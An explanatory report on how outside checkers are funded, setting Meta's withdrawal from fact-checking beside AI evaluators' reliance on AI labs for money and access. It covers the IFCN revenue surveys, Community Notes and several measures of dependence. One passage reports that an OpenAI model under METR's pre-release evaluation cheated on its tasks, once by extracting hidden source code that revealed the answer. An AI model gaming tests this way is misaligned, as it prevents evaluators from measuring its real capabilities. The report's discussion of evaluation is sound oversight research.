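# What Meta's Retreat from Fact-Checking Implies for Funding Outside AI Evaluators

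## Outside checkers and who pays them

An outside checker is an organisation, separate from a company, that examines the company's products, conduct or content and reports what it finds. Accounting firms examine company accounts, rating agencies examine bonds, fact-checkers examine public claims, and a few newer organisations examine artificial intelligence (AI) models. The work takes skilled staff and time, and most of the people who benefit from it don't pay for it. The checker's sponsor is whoever does pay, which is sometimes a foundation or a government and often the company being examined.

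Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, was for several years the largest sponsor of fact-checking. It began paying outside fact-checkers after the 2016 US election and announced in January 2025 that it would stop doing so in the United States. By September 2026 it was testing Community Notes, a possible replacement that relies on corrections from users, in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Some companies that develop AI now let outside organisations test their models, and some pay them for it. This raises the question of whether those organisations are as dependent on AI companies as the fact-checkers were on Meta in 2024.

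### A viral post and an unreleased model

In February 2026 a Facebook post, supposedly from the chief executive of the British restaurant chain Toby Carvery, promised a free hamper to everyone who liked it and commented "Special". *Post offering free Toby Carvery hamper is fake* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, checked the offer. Staff asked the chain's owner, Mitchells & Butlers, whose spokesperson said the offer was not genuine. They also searched for the named executive and found no connection with either company. A reverse image search indicated that the post's picture of a man holding a hamper was made with Google's AI. Full Fact's *Social media* page lists the check as part of its work for Meta's programme.

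Meta decides what happens to a post after a fact-checker has rated it. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which covers countries outside the United States, software identifies likely falsehoods from signals such as user reports and disbelieving comments, and fact-checkers also find posts themselves. They rate each post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. If the rating is False or Altered, Meta attaches a notice, shows the post to far fewer people, treats near-identical copies the same way and restricts accounts that keep sharing such material. It does not delete a post merely because of a fact-check, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. If Meta ended the arrangement, Full Fact could still publish its article about the hamper, but it would lose the income, and the post would no longer carry a notice.

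Labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. AI evaluators are outside checkers that test those models or review a lab's safety claims. In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested before release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and answered a questionnaire about risk.

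METR used a series of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time, based partly on test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-run trend.

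Full Fact needed nothing from Meta to investigate the hamper post, because the post was public and a restaurant company provided the decisive answer. METR, however, could not have begun its work without OpenAI, and its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report.

METR's test was an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The paper uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An AI audit is an outside check of a lab's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information, and is more demanding than a single test. An auditor might read governance records, interview staff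 and examine models that the lab uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues judge that most outside work so far has been measurement rather than verification, partly because labs have seldom made claims specific enough to verify. They also expect audits to cost more when they are meant to give more confidence, so a move from evaluations to audits would probably increase the bill.

### The possible payers

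Fact-checkers have usually lived on money from platforms, philanthropic grants and public donations, as the Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) notes; the Lab, at Duke University, counts fact-checking projects around the world. For organisations that assess AI, Brundage and colleagues describe a combination of philanthropy and payments from labs, and they list several arrangements that could take over some of the load. Sponsors differ in what they may want for their money:

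- The checked company may want early warning of a fault, but it may also want a favourable report that it can show to customers and regulators.
- An industry pool, into which several companies pay and from which a separate body hires the checkers, may want to protect the reputation of the whole trade at a modest cost to each member.
- A foundation may want to reduce a harm that its donors care about, and may move its money when it comes to think another harm is worse.
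- A government may want evidence for its regulators and protection for its citizens, though its priorities can change at an election and its own ministers are among the people whom fact-checkers check.
- Customers and readers may want an answer to a practical question, such as whether a model is safe to use in a hospital, and may see little reason to pay for a finding that they can read for free.

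Brundage and colleagues regard insurers as natural buyers of accurate audits, because a company that insures a lab against claims loses money if it underestimates the danger. They also say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to having the audited company pay work, and they don't recommend any of them yet.

Most checkers have more than one sponsor, but this protects them less than it might seem to, because sponsors can withdraw at the same time. In 2025 Meta withdrew from fact-checking in the United States, and the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, cut media funding in many poorer countries. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) describes a field that began the year with two main sources of revenue, grants and Meta, and ended it with many organisations having only one.

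### The argument from fact-checking to AI

People worried about how AI evaluators will support themselves can draw a warning from this history, as the following steps explain.

1. Fact-checkers came to depend on one company, Meta.
2. Meta could leave at little cost to itself.
3. Meta left when its interests changed.
4. AI evaluators depend on labs in the same respects.
5. AI evaluators are therefore exposed to the same loss, unless their money comes from somewhere else.

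Many fact-checkers depended on Meta, though some did so more than others. The Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects in Meta's programme and warned that many had come to rely on it. In an interview for Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?*, Alan Duke, co-founder of the American fact-checker Lead Stories, said that Meta "pretty much built the global fact-checking industry". Natália Leal, who runs the Brazilian fact-checker Agência Lupa, told the same reporters that her organisation had expected this moment from the start and had planned its finances accordingly. She worried more about groups created specifically to work with Meta. It would be useful to know what separated the fact-checkers that depended on Meta from those that did not.

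The consequences for Meta of ending the programme probably varied by country. Lead Stories had signed a new contract for 2025 only two weeks before the announcement, but Meta ended the US programme anyway. A Meta spokesperson said the company would consider its obligations before changing anything outside the United States. Michigan Public pointed to European Union rules that require platforms to act against disinformation, and to Brazil, where prosecutors demanded details of Meta's plans. If legal duties slowed Meta down, outside evaluation of AI may depend as much on law as on who pays for it.

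Meta's reasons are disputed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the fact-checkers were too politically biased and that their work had contributed to censorship. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board (a panel that Meta convened to review its decisions and funds through a trust), said, speaking for himself, that the decision "certainly looks like this is buckling to political pressure". The New York Times had reported that Zuckerberg decided on the overhaul after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect, in late November 2024. If McConnell is right, a checker could do excellent work and still lose its sponsor, whereas Zuckerberg's account implies that Meta left because it was dissatisfied with the work, and that a checker with a better reputation for fairness might have kept its contract. Meta's interests may have changed under either account, but an AI evaluator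 would draw different lessons from each.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison in step 4, particularly on the words "in the same respects". Labs take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and an evaluator that wants to test the next model has to stay on cooperative terms with its developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, likewise see independent evaluation as depending on the goodwill of a few companies. But goodwill covers both money and access, and an evaluator may need a lab for only one of them. An evaluator funded entirely by grants could still pay its staff if a lab shut it out, but it might have nothing to test before release. A fact-checker that lost Meta's money, by contrast, still had access to the posts because they remained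 public.

The conclusion assumes that another sponsor would be more reliable. Foundations and governments can also withdraw funding, as fact-checkers discovered in 2025. A new sponsor also might not bring access to unreleased models, which only the labs can grant.

### Survival and independence

The argument above is about sponsors leaving, which stops or shrinks the checking. A sponsor that stays can also do harm if the checker softens its findings to keep the money. Knowing whether a checker will survive tells us little about whether it is free to report what it finds, and vice versa.

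Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They ask whether evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and other resources. They also ask whether evaluators have the practical means to run and repeat tests, and can keep going over time. An evaluator may be free to publish but rely on resources it could lose, or be well resourced but limited in what it may say. Adan and colleagues count all of these conditions as necessary for independent evaluation. "Independence" ordinarily means only freedom from undue influence, and this narrower sense makes it easier to see when a checker has that freedom but lacks the means to continue.

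Credit rating agencies had enough paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis, but they lacked the freedom to rate independently, or at least had little inclination to use it. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities that the banks were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would grant it. An agency that held firm risked losing the fee to a competitor. Securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and both the ratings and the securities collapsed with the housing market.

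*Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that Meta's programme was the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center's main source of revenue, and that its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, felt the effects of the company's pullback directly. The programme's rules let fact-checkers reach their ratings independently of Meta, but that independence did not protect the centre's income.

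Many cases fall between these two, including METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the report only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. It also said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By METR's account, OpenAI did not interfere, but a checker's independence also depends on what the company is able to do. Staff who know that a company can block a report, or refuse access next time, may write more cautiously without anyone asking them to.

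The Reporters' Lab found that most fact-checking projects were still operating in 2026 despite the loss of funding. But 38% of the organisations surveyed by the International Fact-Checking Network had cut full-time staff during 2025, and the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56% in a year. The network could not tell whether organisations had narrowed their coverage deliberately or because their budgets were shrinking.

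## Meta's fact-checking programme, 2016 to 2026

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its fact-checking programme in December 2016. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, was one of the first organisations to join. On the day Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, two PolitiFact journalists, Catalanello and Sanders (2025), described how it worked. Fact-checkers decided whether a post was accurate, while Meta decided almost everything else, including which posts they could rate and what effect a rating had.

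### From accreditation to payment

To join the programme, an organisation needs accreditation. In most of the world this comes from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit, has run since 2015. In Europe it can also come from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The IFCN's code requires members to disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and to document each check well enough for others to repeat it. The Journal (2025), an Irish news site in the programme, noted that members also face an extensive annual audit and may have no ties to parties or candidates. Accreditation meant that Meta did not have to vouch for the fact-checkers itself. But the IFCN was not wholly separate from Meta or the fact-checkers. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, and Meta gave the IFCN a $1 million grant for work on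 climate misinformation, as Fox News reported.

Meta's software sends accredited fact-checkers a list of suspect posts. During major news events, it also groups posts by keyword, as it did for COVID-19 and elections. In 2018 the Guardian published a claim that Facebook had asked fact-checkers to prioritize falsehoods about its advertisers. Facebook denied this in *Responding to The Guardian* (2018), saying that fact-checkers could check any or none of the posts on the list and could also rate posts that weren't on it. Even so, a small team probably spends much of its time on listed posts, which gives Meta some influence over what gets checked. Meta's rules also let it show a suspect post to fewer people before any fact-checker has looked at it.

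The fact-checker investigates, writes an article and picks one of six ratings. Meta defined the ratings but does not change the ones fact-checkers choose, according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. People who disagree with a rating can appeal, or correct the post and have the rating lifted.

Meta then attaches a notice and reduces the post's reach. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) put the reduction at more than 80% of future views, on average, for an article rated false. Better evidence comes from a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, which Indicator, a publication about digital deception, described in January 2026. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded data on 944 false stories that the team reviewed. The researchers compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it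 left alone, either because the team lacked time or because it could not find definitive evidence. Fact-checks reduced the reach of false stories on Facebook, though some of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour rather than Meta's penalties. The comparison is imperfect, since a claim that fact-checkers can't settle may spread differently from one they can.

One check can affect many posts because software copies the notice onto near-identical ones. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites a figure of 49.34 million labelled pieces of content in the European Union during 2025. Mündges coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, so he has an interest in the programme's survival, but the figure comes from Meta's own filings under the EU's code on disinformation.

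Meta pays each organisation under a contract, and outsiders know little about the terms. XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* reports that a representative of the Polish fact-checker Demagog declined to give reporters details of its contract, citing a confidentiality clause. Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many contracts outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. A sponsor can therefore cut a fact-checker's income substantially without ending the programme or announcing the cut.

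### What Meta decided alone

Meta set the limits of what fact-checkers could label. The best-known limit is the exemption for politicians. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* lists "opinion and speech from politicians" as outside the programme, and The Journal adds that the exemption covers election candidates. PolitiFact could publish an article about a senator's false claim, but Meta would put no notice on the senator's post. The programme therefore excluded some of the people whose false claims were likely to reach the most voters.

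Other limits attracted less attention. If Meta has already labelled a picture as AI-generated, fact-checkers may not rate it merely for being fake, though they may rate a separate false claim in the same post. Meta also discourages them from labelling posts by publishers in other countries, according to Mündges. Since the American programme ended, a false story from an American publisher can reach users in France or Kenya without a fact-check or a note, because users outside the United States don't see the notes that Americans write.

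Meta also made all the decisions about removal. It deletes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections and similar political processes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, confirms that this policy has not changed. The company consults outside experts on those decisions under an arrangement separate from the fact-checking programme. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, told Catalanello and Sanders that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that Meta "always held the cards".

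Brown is right that Meta made the decisions. But someone whose post lost most of its future audience could fairly complain that the fact-checker's rating had done more than add a footnote. Meta had designed the penalty, but it followed automatically, or nearly so, from the rating. The fact-checkers had a good deal of independence in reaching their findings but very little say over the consequences, and they took much of the blame for both.

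### Growth and the American shutdown

Woodford (2018) reported in *Expanding Fact-Checking to Photos and Videos* that the programme had 27 partners in 17 countries by September 2018, and that all of them could now rate pictures and videos as well as articles. By early 2025 the Reporters' Lab found nearly 160 projects on Meta's list, and Catalanello and Sanders counted arrangements in about 119 countries.

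Fact-checking as a whole grew over the same years, from about 180 projects at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024. Meta's money must have paid for part of this growth, but not all of it, because the number of projects had already risen from 110 in 2014 before Meta paid anyone, and most projects were never in the programme. Growth had also slowed sharply by 2022, well before Meta withdrew.

Zuckerberg announced the change, which affected contracts with ten American partners, in a five-minute video on 7 January 2025. Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States that March, and three weeks later it made the notes public and shut down the fact-checking programme, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

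### Why Meta withdrew

Zuckerberg gave several reasons. He accused the fact-checkers of political bias and said they had "destroyed more trust than they have created", particularly in the United States. He described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point towards free speech. He also said that Meta's complex moderation systems made mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, repeated the accusation of bias on Fox News the same day and called the programme "well-intentioned at the outset".

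The point about mistakes is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the automated filters that Meta was also cutting back, which fact-checkers did not run. The charge of bias does apply to fact-checkers, and Zuckerberg provided no evidence for it, as Indicator noted. In 2021, Meta had described the programme favourably, citing a survey in which 63% of people who had seen the warning screens thought Meta applied them fairly. The survey is some evidence against a general loss of trust, but it was almost four years old when Zuckerberg made the charge, and impressions of fairness can't establish whether the choice of claims to check favoured one side.

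Critics believe that Meta was bargaining with the incoming government. Donald Trump had accused Zuckerberg of interfering in the 2020 election and had threatened in 2024 to send him to prison. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said "Probably, yeah." Trump was guessing, and he had an interest in appearing powerful, so his answer is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons. Nora Benavidez of Free Press, an American advocacy group, argued that Meta wanted both to shed responsibility for its users and to align itself with the new president. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* goes further and argues that platforms now give up their work on the accuracy of information in return for political favour, and so avoid regulation aimed at them.

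Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes Meta's retreat to both Zuckerberg's fear of retribution from Trump and his frustration with the high error rates of Meta's systems. This seems to us the most plausible account on present evidence, if only because the two motives are compatible. Frustration alone doesn't easily explain why Meta acted days before the inauguration. The company had also kept the programme in places where governments wanted it. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, under pressure from the European Union, the two companies agreed to fact-check claims about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, after a surge there in July left nearly 100 people dead. Zuckerberg's defenders could reply that he had singled out the United States as the place where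 fact-checkers did most harm to trust, so his own explanation would also predict an American shutdown.

Many of the people who have written about the decision had ties to the programme. PolitiFact lost a contract, and Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator helped to set up the programme in 2016 as director of the IFCN. Their accounts of how it worked agree with Meta's published rules, but their views of Zuckerberg's motives deserve more caution.

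### How Community Notes works

Community Notes relies on volunteers to correct posts. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, which Meta requested, describes the procedure. A volunteer must be over 18, have an account more than six months old with no serious violations, and either verify a phone number or use two-factor authentication. Meta admits people gradually and at random from a waiting list. A contributor writes a note on a public post with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful or unhelpful.

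An algorithm then decides whether to publish the note. Meta adapted the algorithm from the one used by X, formerly Twitter. It looks for notes rated as helpful by contributors who have usually disagreed with one another, so fifty approving votes from people who always vote together count for little. The algorithm works only from past ratings and has no information about anyone's politics. An expert who advised the Board said that the main division it detects in some country might be over a football star.

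Notes can go on opinions and on posts by politicians, both of which the fact-checking programme exempted. However, Meta does not reduce the reach of a post with a note or give the person who posted it a strike. According to Mündges, every copy of a post also needs its own note, whereas a fact-check can spread automatically to near-identical posts.

Meta has published few figures about the results, and those are hard to interpret. In September 2025 it said that about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which about 6% (roughly 900) had appeared. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Meta also said it was adding notes to twice as many posts per day as the American fact-checking programme had labelled.

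Mündges compared the 50,000 notes with the 49 million labels in Europe. The European total includes every copy that software found, so it greatly overstates the number of separate claims that fact-checkers examined. But a label on a copy is as useful to the reader who sees it as a label on the original. The European total is about 135,000 labels a day, compared with an average of about 100 notes a day in the United States since April 2025. Unless the old American programme was tiny compared with the European one, Meta's claim to have doubled its output probably leaves out labels on copies. Public data on the size of the old American programme would settle the question, but Mündges knew of none.

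Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked and found to be false since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one. The rate was 20.5% on X, where the notes system is several years older. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The sample reflects one newsroom's choices, and volunteers may be correcting other falsehoods that AFP never examined, but the result suggests that notes rarely appear on the claims that fact-checkers consider most important. A Meta spokesperson replied that its system was newer than X's and needed time to establish itself.

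Most other evidence comes from X, which releases its data. One study the Board cites found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Another found that X published 8.3% of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most of a viral post's eventual audience has seen it. However, some studies found that a post spreads less once a note appears on it, and that people regard notes as more legitimate than generic warnings. Professional fact-checkers are among the sources that notes on X cite most often. The Board therefore expects that cutting support for fact-checkers would leave volunteers with fewer reliable sources, so notes might work less well as a replacement for fact-checking than alongside it.

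### The Latin American test

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. People in the 16 countries can sign up as contributors. The public sees no notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta said it hoped that notes would become its standard way of adding context and end the need for the fact-checking programme, but it gave no date.

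LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, says that fourteen organisations in the region take part in Meta's programme. The network welcomed notes as an addition to fact-checking but objected to their replacing it. It also complained that Meta had presented no evidence that notes work in the United States beyond general figures on their number and reach.

The Oversight Board's position became firmer over the year. In November 2025 Meta asked it which countries to leave out of an expansion of Community Notes. Meta did not ask whether fact-checking should continue, and the Board took no position on that in its opinion of March 2026. The Board advised Meta to hold notes back from countries with repressive governments until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. It gave similar advice about countries in conflict and countries with a history of organised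 disinformation. In June Meta said it would implement part of the Board's recommendation on criteria for choosing countries. Its September list of countries nevertheless includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, where people can be imprisoned for criticising the government. No notes are public there yet, but contributors have started to sign up.

The day after the test began, the Board urged Meta "not to consider community notes a direct replacement for fact-checking", according to an AFP report in Geo News. This was advice, which Meta can ignore.

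Mündges's more practical objection was that Meta had not said what result would count as success, such as how many notes it needed to publish, how quickly, or on what share of viral falsehoods. Meta also had not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries. A fact-checker in Peru or Colombia who wants to keep a contract therefore has no target to meet, and good work may make no difference to the decision.

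### What happened to income

In February 2026, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) surveyed its members about the previous year. Replies came from 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of the membership. The table compares their answers with those in the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
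| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Organisations in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Organisations in TikTok's programme | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| Organisations whose total revenue fell | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

We do not put much weight on the exact size of the fall in Meta's share. The average shares in the IFCN's charts add up to more than 100% in both years, and the excess was much larger in 2024. This may be because the network averaged each source only over the organisations that reported receiving money from it. The Reporters' Lab read the 2024 figure in roughly this way, as an average for Meta's partners alone. If the method changed between the two surveys, some of the apparent drop would come from that change. Meta's share of a budget can also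 fall when a new grant arrives, even if Meta pays the same amount.

The figures on total revenue and staff don't have this problem, and they changed even more. Almost half the organisations reported rising revenue in 2024, but a year later almost half reported falling revenue. The International Fact-Checking Network also asked members to describe their finances, and about 67% of those who answered called themselves vulnerable, which the survey defined by weaknesses such as short grants, thin reserves or dependence on a single funder. Another 9% said they were in crisis, for example because they had trouble meeting payroll or might close within six months, while 23% described themselves as sustainable.

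TikTok runs its own smaller programme, and most of its fact-checkers in 2024 also worked for Meta. Slightly more organisations took part in 2025, but the average share of revenue from TikTok fell by more than half. TikTok may have been paying each partner less, though the uncertainty about the averages applies here too. For organisations with both contracts, TikTok's funding offered less protection than it appeared to, because both companies were in the same business and under much the same political pressure.

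Meta was only one cause of the losses. The end of American foreign aid also affected many of the same organisations that year, and the survey had no question about which loss had led to which cut.

### Why most projects kept going

The number of fact-checking projects changed little by comparison. The Reporters' Lab counted 464 at the peak in 2024, 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 on 1 June 2026, a fall of about 6% overall. Thirteen projects stopped publishing in 2024 and more than 30 did in 2025, so closures more than doubled, but from a low base. New projects fell from 13 to ten. In the United States, where Meta ended the programme outright, the number of projects fell from 65 to 61 during 2025.

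Income appears to have fallen much further than the number of active projects, though the two sources measure different things. The IFCN asked how many organisations had lost revenue but did not publish the total amount lost. The Lab counts any project that is still publishing, so a team that shrinks from twelve people to four and stops checking health claims still counts as one project. Much of the damage therefore happened inside organisations that the Lab still counts as active.

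Only about a third of fact-checking projects were in Meta's programme to begin with, and Meta ended only the American contracts. Most partners elsewhere seem to have received less money, and they could cover the shortfall by letting staff go. Some fact-checkers are desks within larger news organisations, which can run a desk at a loss for a while if they want to. About 35% of the organisations in the IFCN survey were for-profit media outlets.

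Closures may also lag behind losses of income, because an organisation can spend its reserves, finish a grant and delay the decision for a year or more. The count was still falling slightly in the first half of 2026, and many of Meta's contracts outside the United States run only to the end of the year. If Meta doesn't renew them, the 2027 census could show a much lower count.

Fact-checkers' expectations provide a rough check. In early 2025, just after Zuckerberg's announcement, 29% of IFCN members expected to cut staff because of it and 8% thought they might have to close. In the end, 38% cut staff, though not necessarily because of the announcement. We can't compare the 8% directly with actual closures, because the Lab counts many projects outside the IFCN, but the 30 or so projects that stopped in 2025 were about 7% of the 2024 peak. The same IFCN report predicted that Meta would phase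 out the programme worldwide by 2026, but it was still operating outside the United States in September 2026.

Fact-checking as a whole has so far contracted rather than collapsed, mostly through smaller teams and narrower coverage. Output may have held up better than staffing. In the first five months of 2025, the number of articles carrying ClaimReview, a tag that helps search engines find fact-checks, was about 6% lower than a year earlier. *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes financial worry at the IFCN's annual conference in June 2026, alongside a sense that the movement had survived. People whose organisations had closed were less likely to attend, and they were also missing from the IFCN's survey. The word "collapse" fits the United States better, because Meta's programme there went from ten partners to none in three months, and it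 also fits a few individual organisations.

### Three fact-checkers after the cuts

Logically Facts, based in Ireland, is the clearest case of a fact-checker that closed. It stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its revenue from both Meta and TikTok, according to the Reporters' Lab. This shows that a European fact-checker could lose its income from Meta even while Meta's programme was officially still running in Europe.

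Check Your Fact belonged to the Daily Caller, a conservative American publication, and was one of Meta's American partners. The Daily Caller stopped updating it in April 2025, the month the American programme ended. The timing suggests that Meta's money had kept it going, but the Reporters' Lab did not give a reason, and the Daily Caller may have had other reasons. Its presence in the programme also complicates the charge of political bias, since Meta's withdrawal took money from a conservative fact-checker as well as from the others. The Dispatch, another conservative site, promised to continue fact-checking and said it had never done the work for Meta's sake. By June 2026 its fact-checking section had published only one article since the previous October. Its editor, Steve Hayes, said that fact-checks had continued to appear within other articles and that he hoped to restart the section.

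The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center depended mainly on Meta and is still operating. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, told an IFCN event in April 2026 that it had kept going by working with government bodies and private companies. Francisco reports that one of these projects, with the police, dealt with online scams, and that Baatar considered it quite a success, though she also described a huge struggle behind the scenes. She said the centre had protected its editorial independence. The police and a fact-checker can easily agree about scams, but if the police become a regular source of income, the centre will find it harder to stay independent when the police make a false claim.

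## What makes a checker dependent, and how to measure it

A checker depends on another organisation if part of its work would stop when that organisation withdrew and it could not soon find a replacement. A fact-checker would go offline if its web host closed the account, but it could move to another host within days. Income is usually much harder to replace, as the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center found after Meta pulled back.

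### Four kinds of dependence

A checker is financially dependent on a sponsor if it could not afford its present work without that sponsor. The sponsor's support can include free services as well as cash. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings, and several ran on free computing credits from technology companies. One was Uhura, a set of tests from Masakhane, an African research community. The team used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI.

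A checker has access dependence when it needs models, data or staff time that only the company it checks can grant. Uhura depended on OpenAI for both access and money. A foundation could have paid for the same tests if OpenAI had withdrawn its credits, but it could not have restored access to OpenAI's models if the company had closed the account.

A checker depends on its sponsor for distribution when the sponsor carries the findings to the public. Fact-checkers have audiences of their own, and the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) found that 62% of its members gained audience in 2025 and only 14% lost it, even as income fell. But someone who reads a fact-checker's website is often not the person about to share the false post, and only Meta can put a notice on a Facebook post. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if its results appeared only in a lab's own launch documents.

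A checker depends on a sponsor for its agenda if the sponsor decides what it checks. Adan and colleagues separate control of the framework (what counts as harm, which measures to use, how to score the results) from control of the content (the tasks, data and languages). In July 2025 a network of government institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the scoring used the lead's instruments. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. The published records don't show whether Kenya chose this division of work.

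One company can control a checker's funding, access, agenda and distribution. Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI labs largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. Meta's control over fact-checkers covered funding, distribution and part of the agenda, but not access.

### Bias, capture and poverty

A checker's funding is evidence of a risk, though critics often treat it as proof that the checker's findings are wrong. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, says an auditor must be willing to disagree with a client's directors whatever the consequences. It adds that economic dependence may inhibit this because the auditor could lose the client over an unwelcome opinion, but an auditor may still resist the pressure.

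A biased checker makes errors that lean in one direction. Suppose an evaluator earns 60% of its income from one lab and reports more favourably on that lab's models than on anyone else's. It may be protecting the fee, or the lab's models may be safer. We can't tell which from its accounts. It would be better to have another evaluator repeat a sample of the work without knowing who made each model. A checker can also be biased without being dependent, as when a rich political activist runs a fact-checking site with their own money.

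A checker is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the organisations it examines. An evaluator that takes nothing from labs can still be at risk if its lead auditor owns shares in one of them and would lose money from a critical report. Brundage and colleagues say that many experts on the most capable AI do hold such shares, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Capture can also happen without a financial interest. Kalkar and colleagues worry about evaluators "embedded" in labs, because evaluation on a lab's terms can come to seem normal, and its purpose can narrow to what the developer needs.

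A lack of money limits how much a checker can do, but it doesn't determine whether someone else can stop it. SAfriSenti, a South African benchmarking project, had no external funding, so no outside sponsor could have ended it by leaving. The team used its universities' hardware and some rented computing, and kept control of the design, data and publication. Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high, though its reliance on volunteers to label data kept it small. An evaluator that received $20 million a year from a single lab could do more, but the lab could end that work by withdrawing its money.

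### Four measures and a worked example

Dependence on money is the easiest kind to measure, and four figures capture most of it:

- Revenue concentration is the share of income that comes from the largest sponsor.
- Months of survival are the reserves divided by the monthly shortfall after a sponsor leaves. The shortfall is monthly costs minus remaining monthly income.
- The notice period is the time for which a sponsor must keep paying after it announces that it will leave.
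- The last figure is the number of sponsors likely to leave for the same reason, together with their combined share of income.

A hypothetical fact-checker receives and spends $400,000 a year. A social media platform pays $240,000, or 60%. A foundation gives $80,000, a second platform pays $50,000, and donations and training bring in $30,000. The organisation has $100,000 in reserves. The first platform then stops paying without notice, and the fact-checker continues its work unchanged.

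| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| Monthly costs | $33,333 | $33,333 |
| Monthly income | $33,333 | $13,333 |
| Monthly shortfall | none | $20,000 |
| Share of income from largest sponsor | 60% | 50% |
| Months of survival | no limit | 5 |

The reserves of $100,000 cover a shortfall of $20,000 a month for five months. If an organisation was breaking even, a quicker way to get this figure is to divide its reserves, in months of costs, by the lost sponsor's share of income. Here, that is 3 divided by 0.6, or 5 months.
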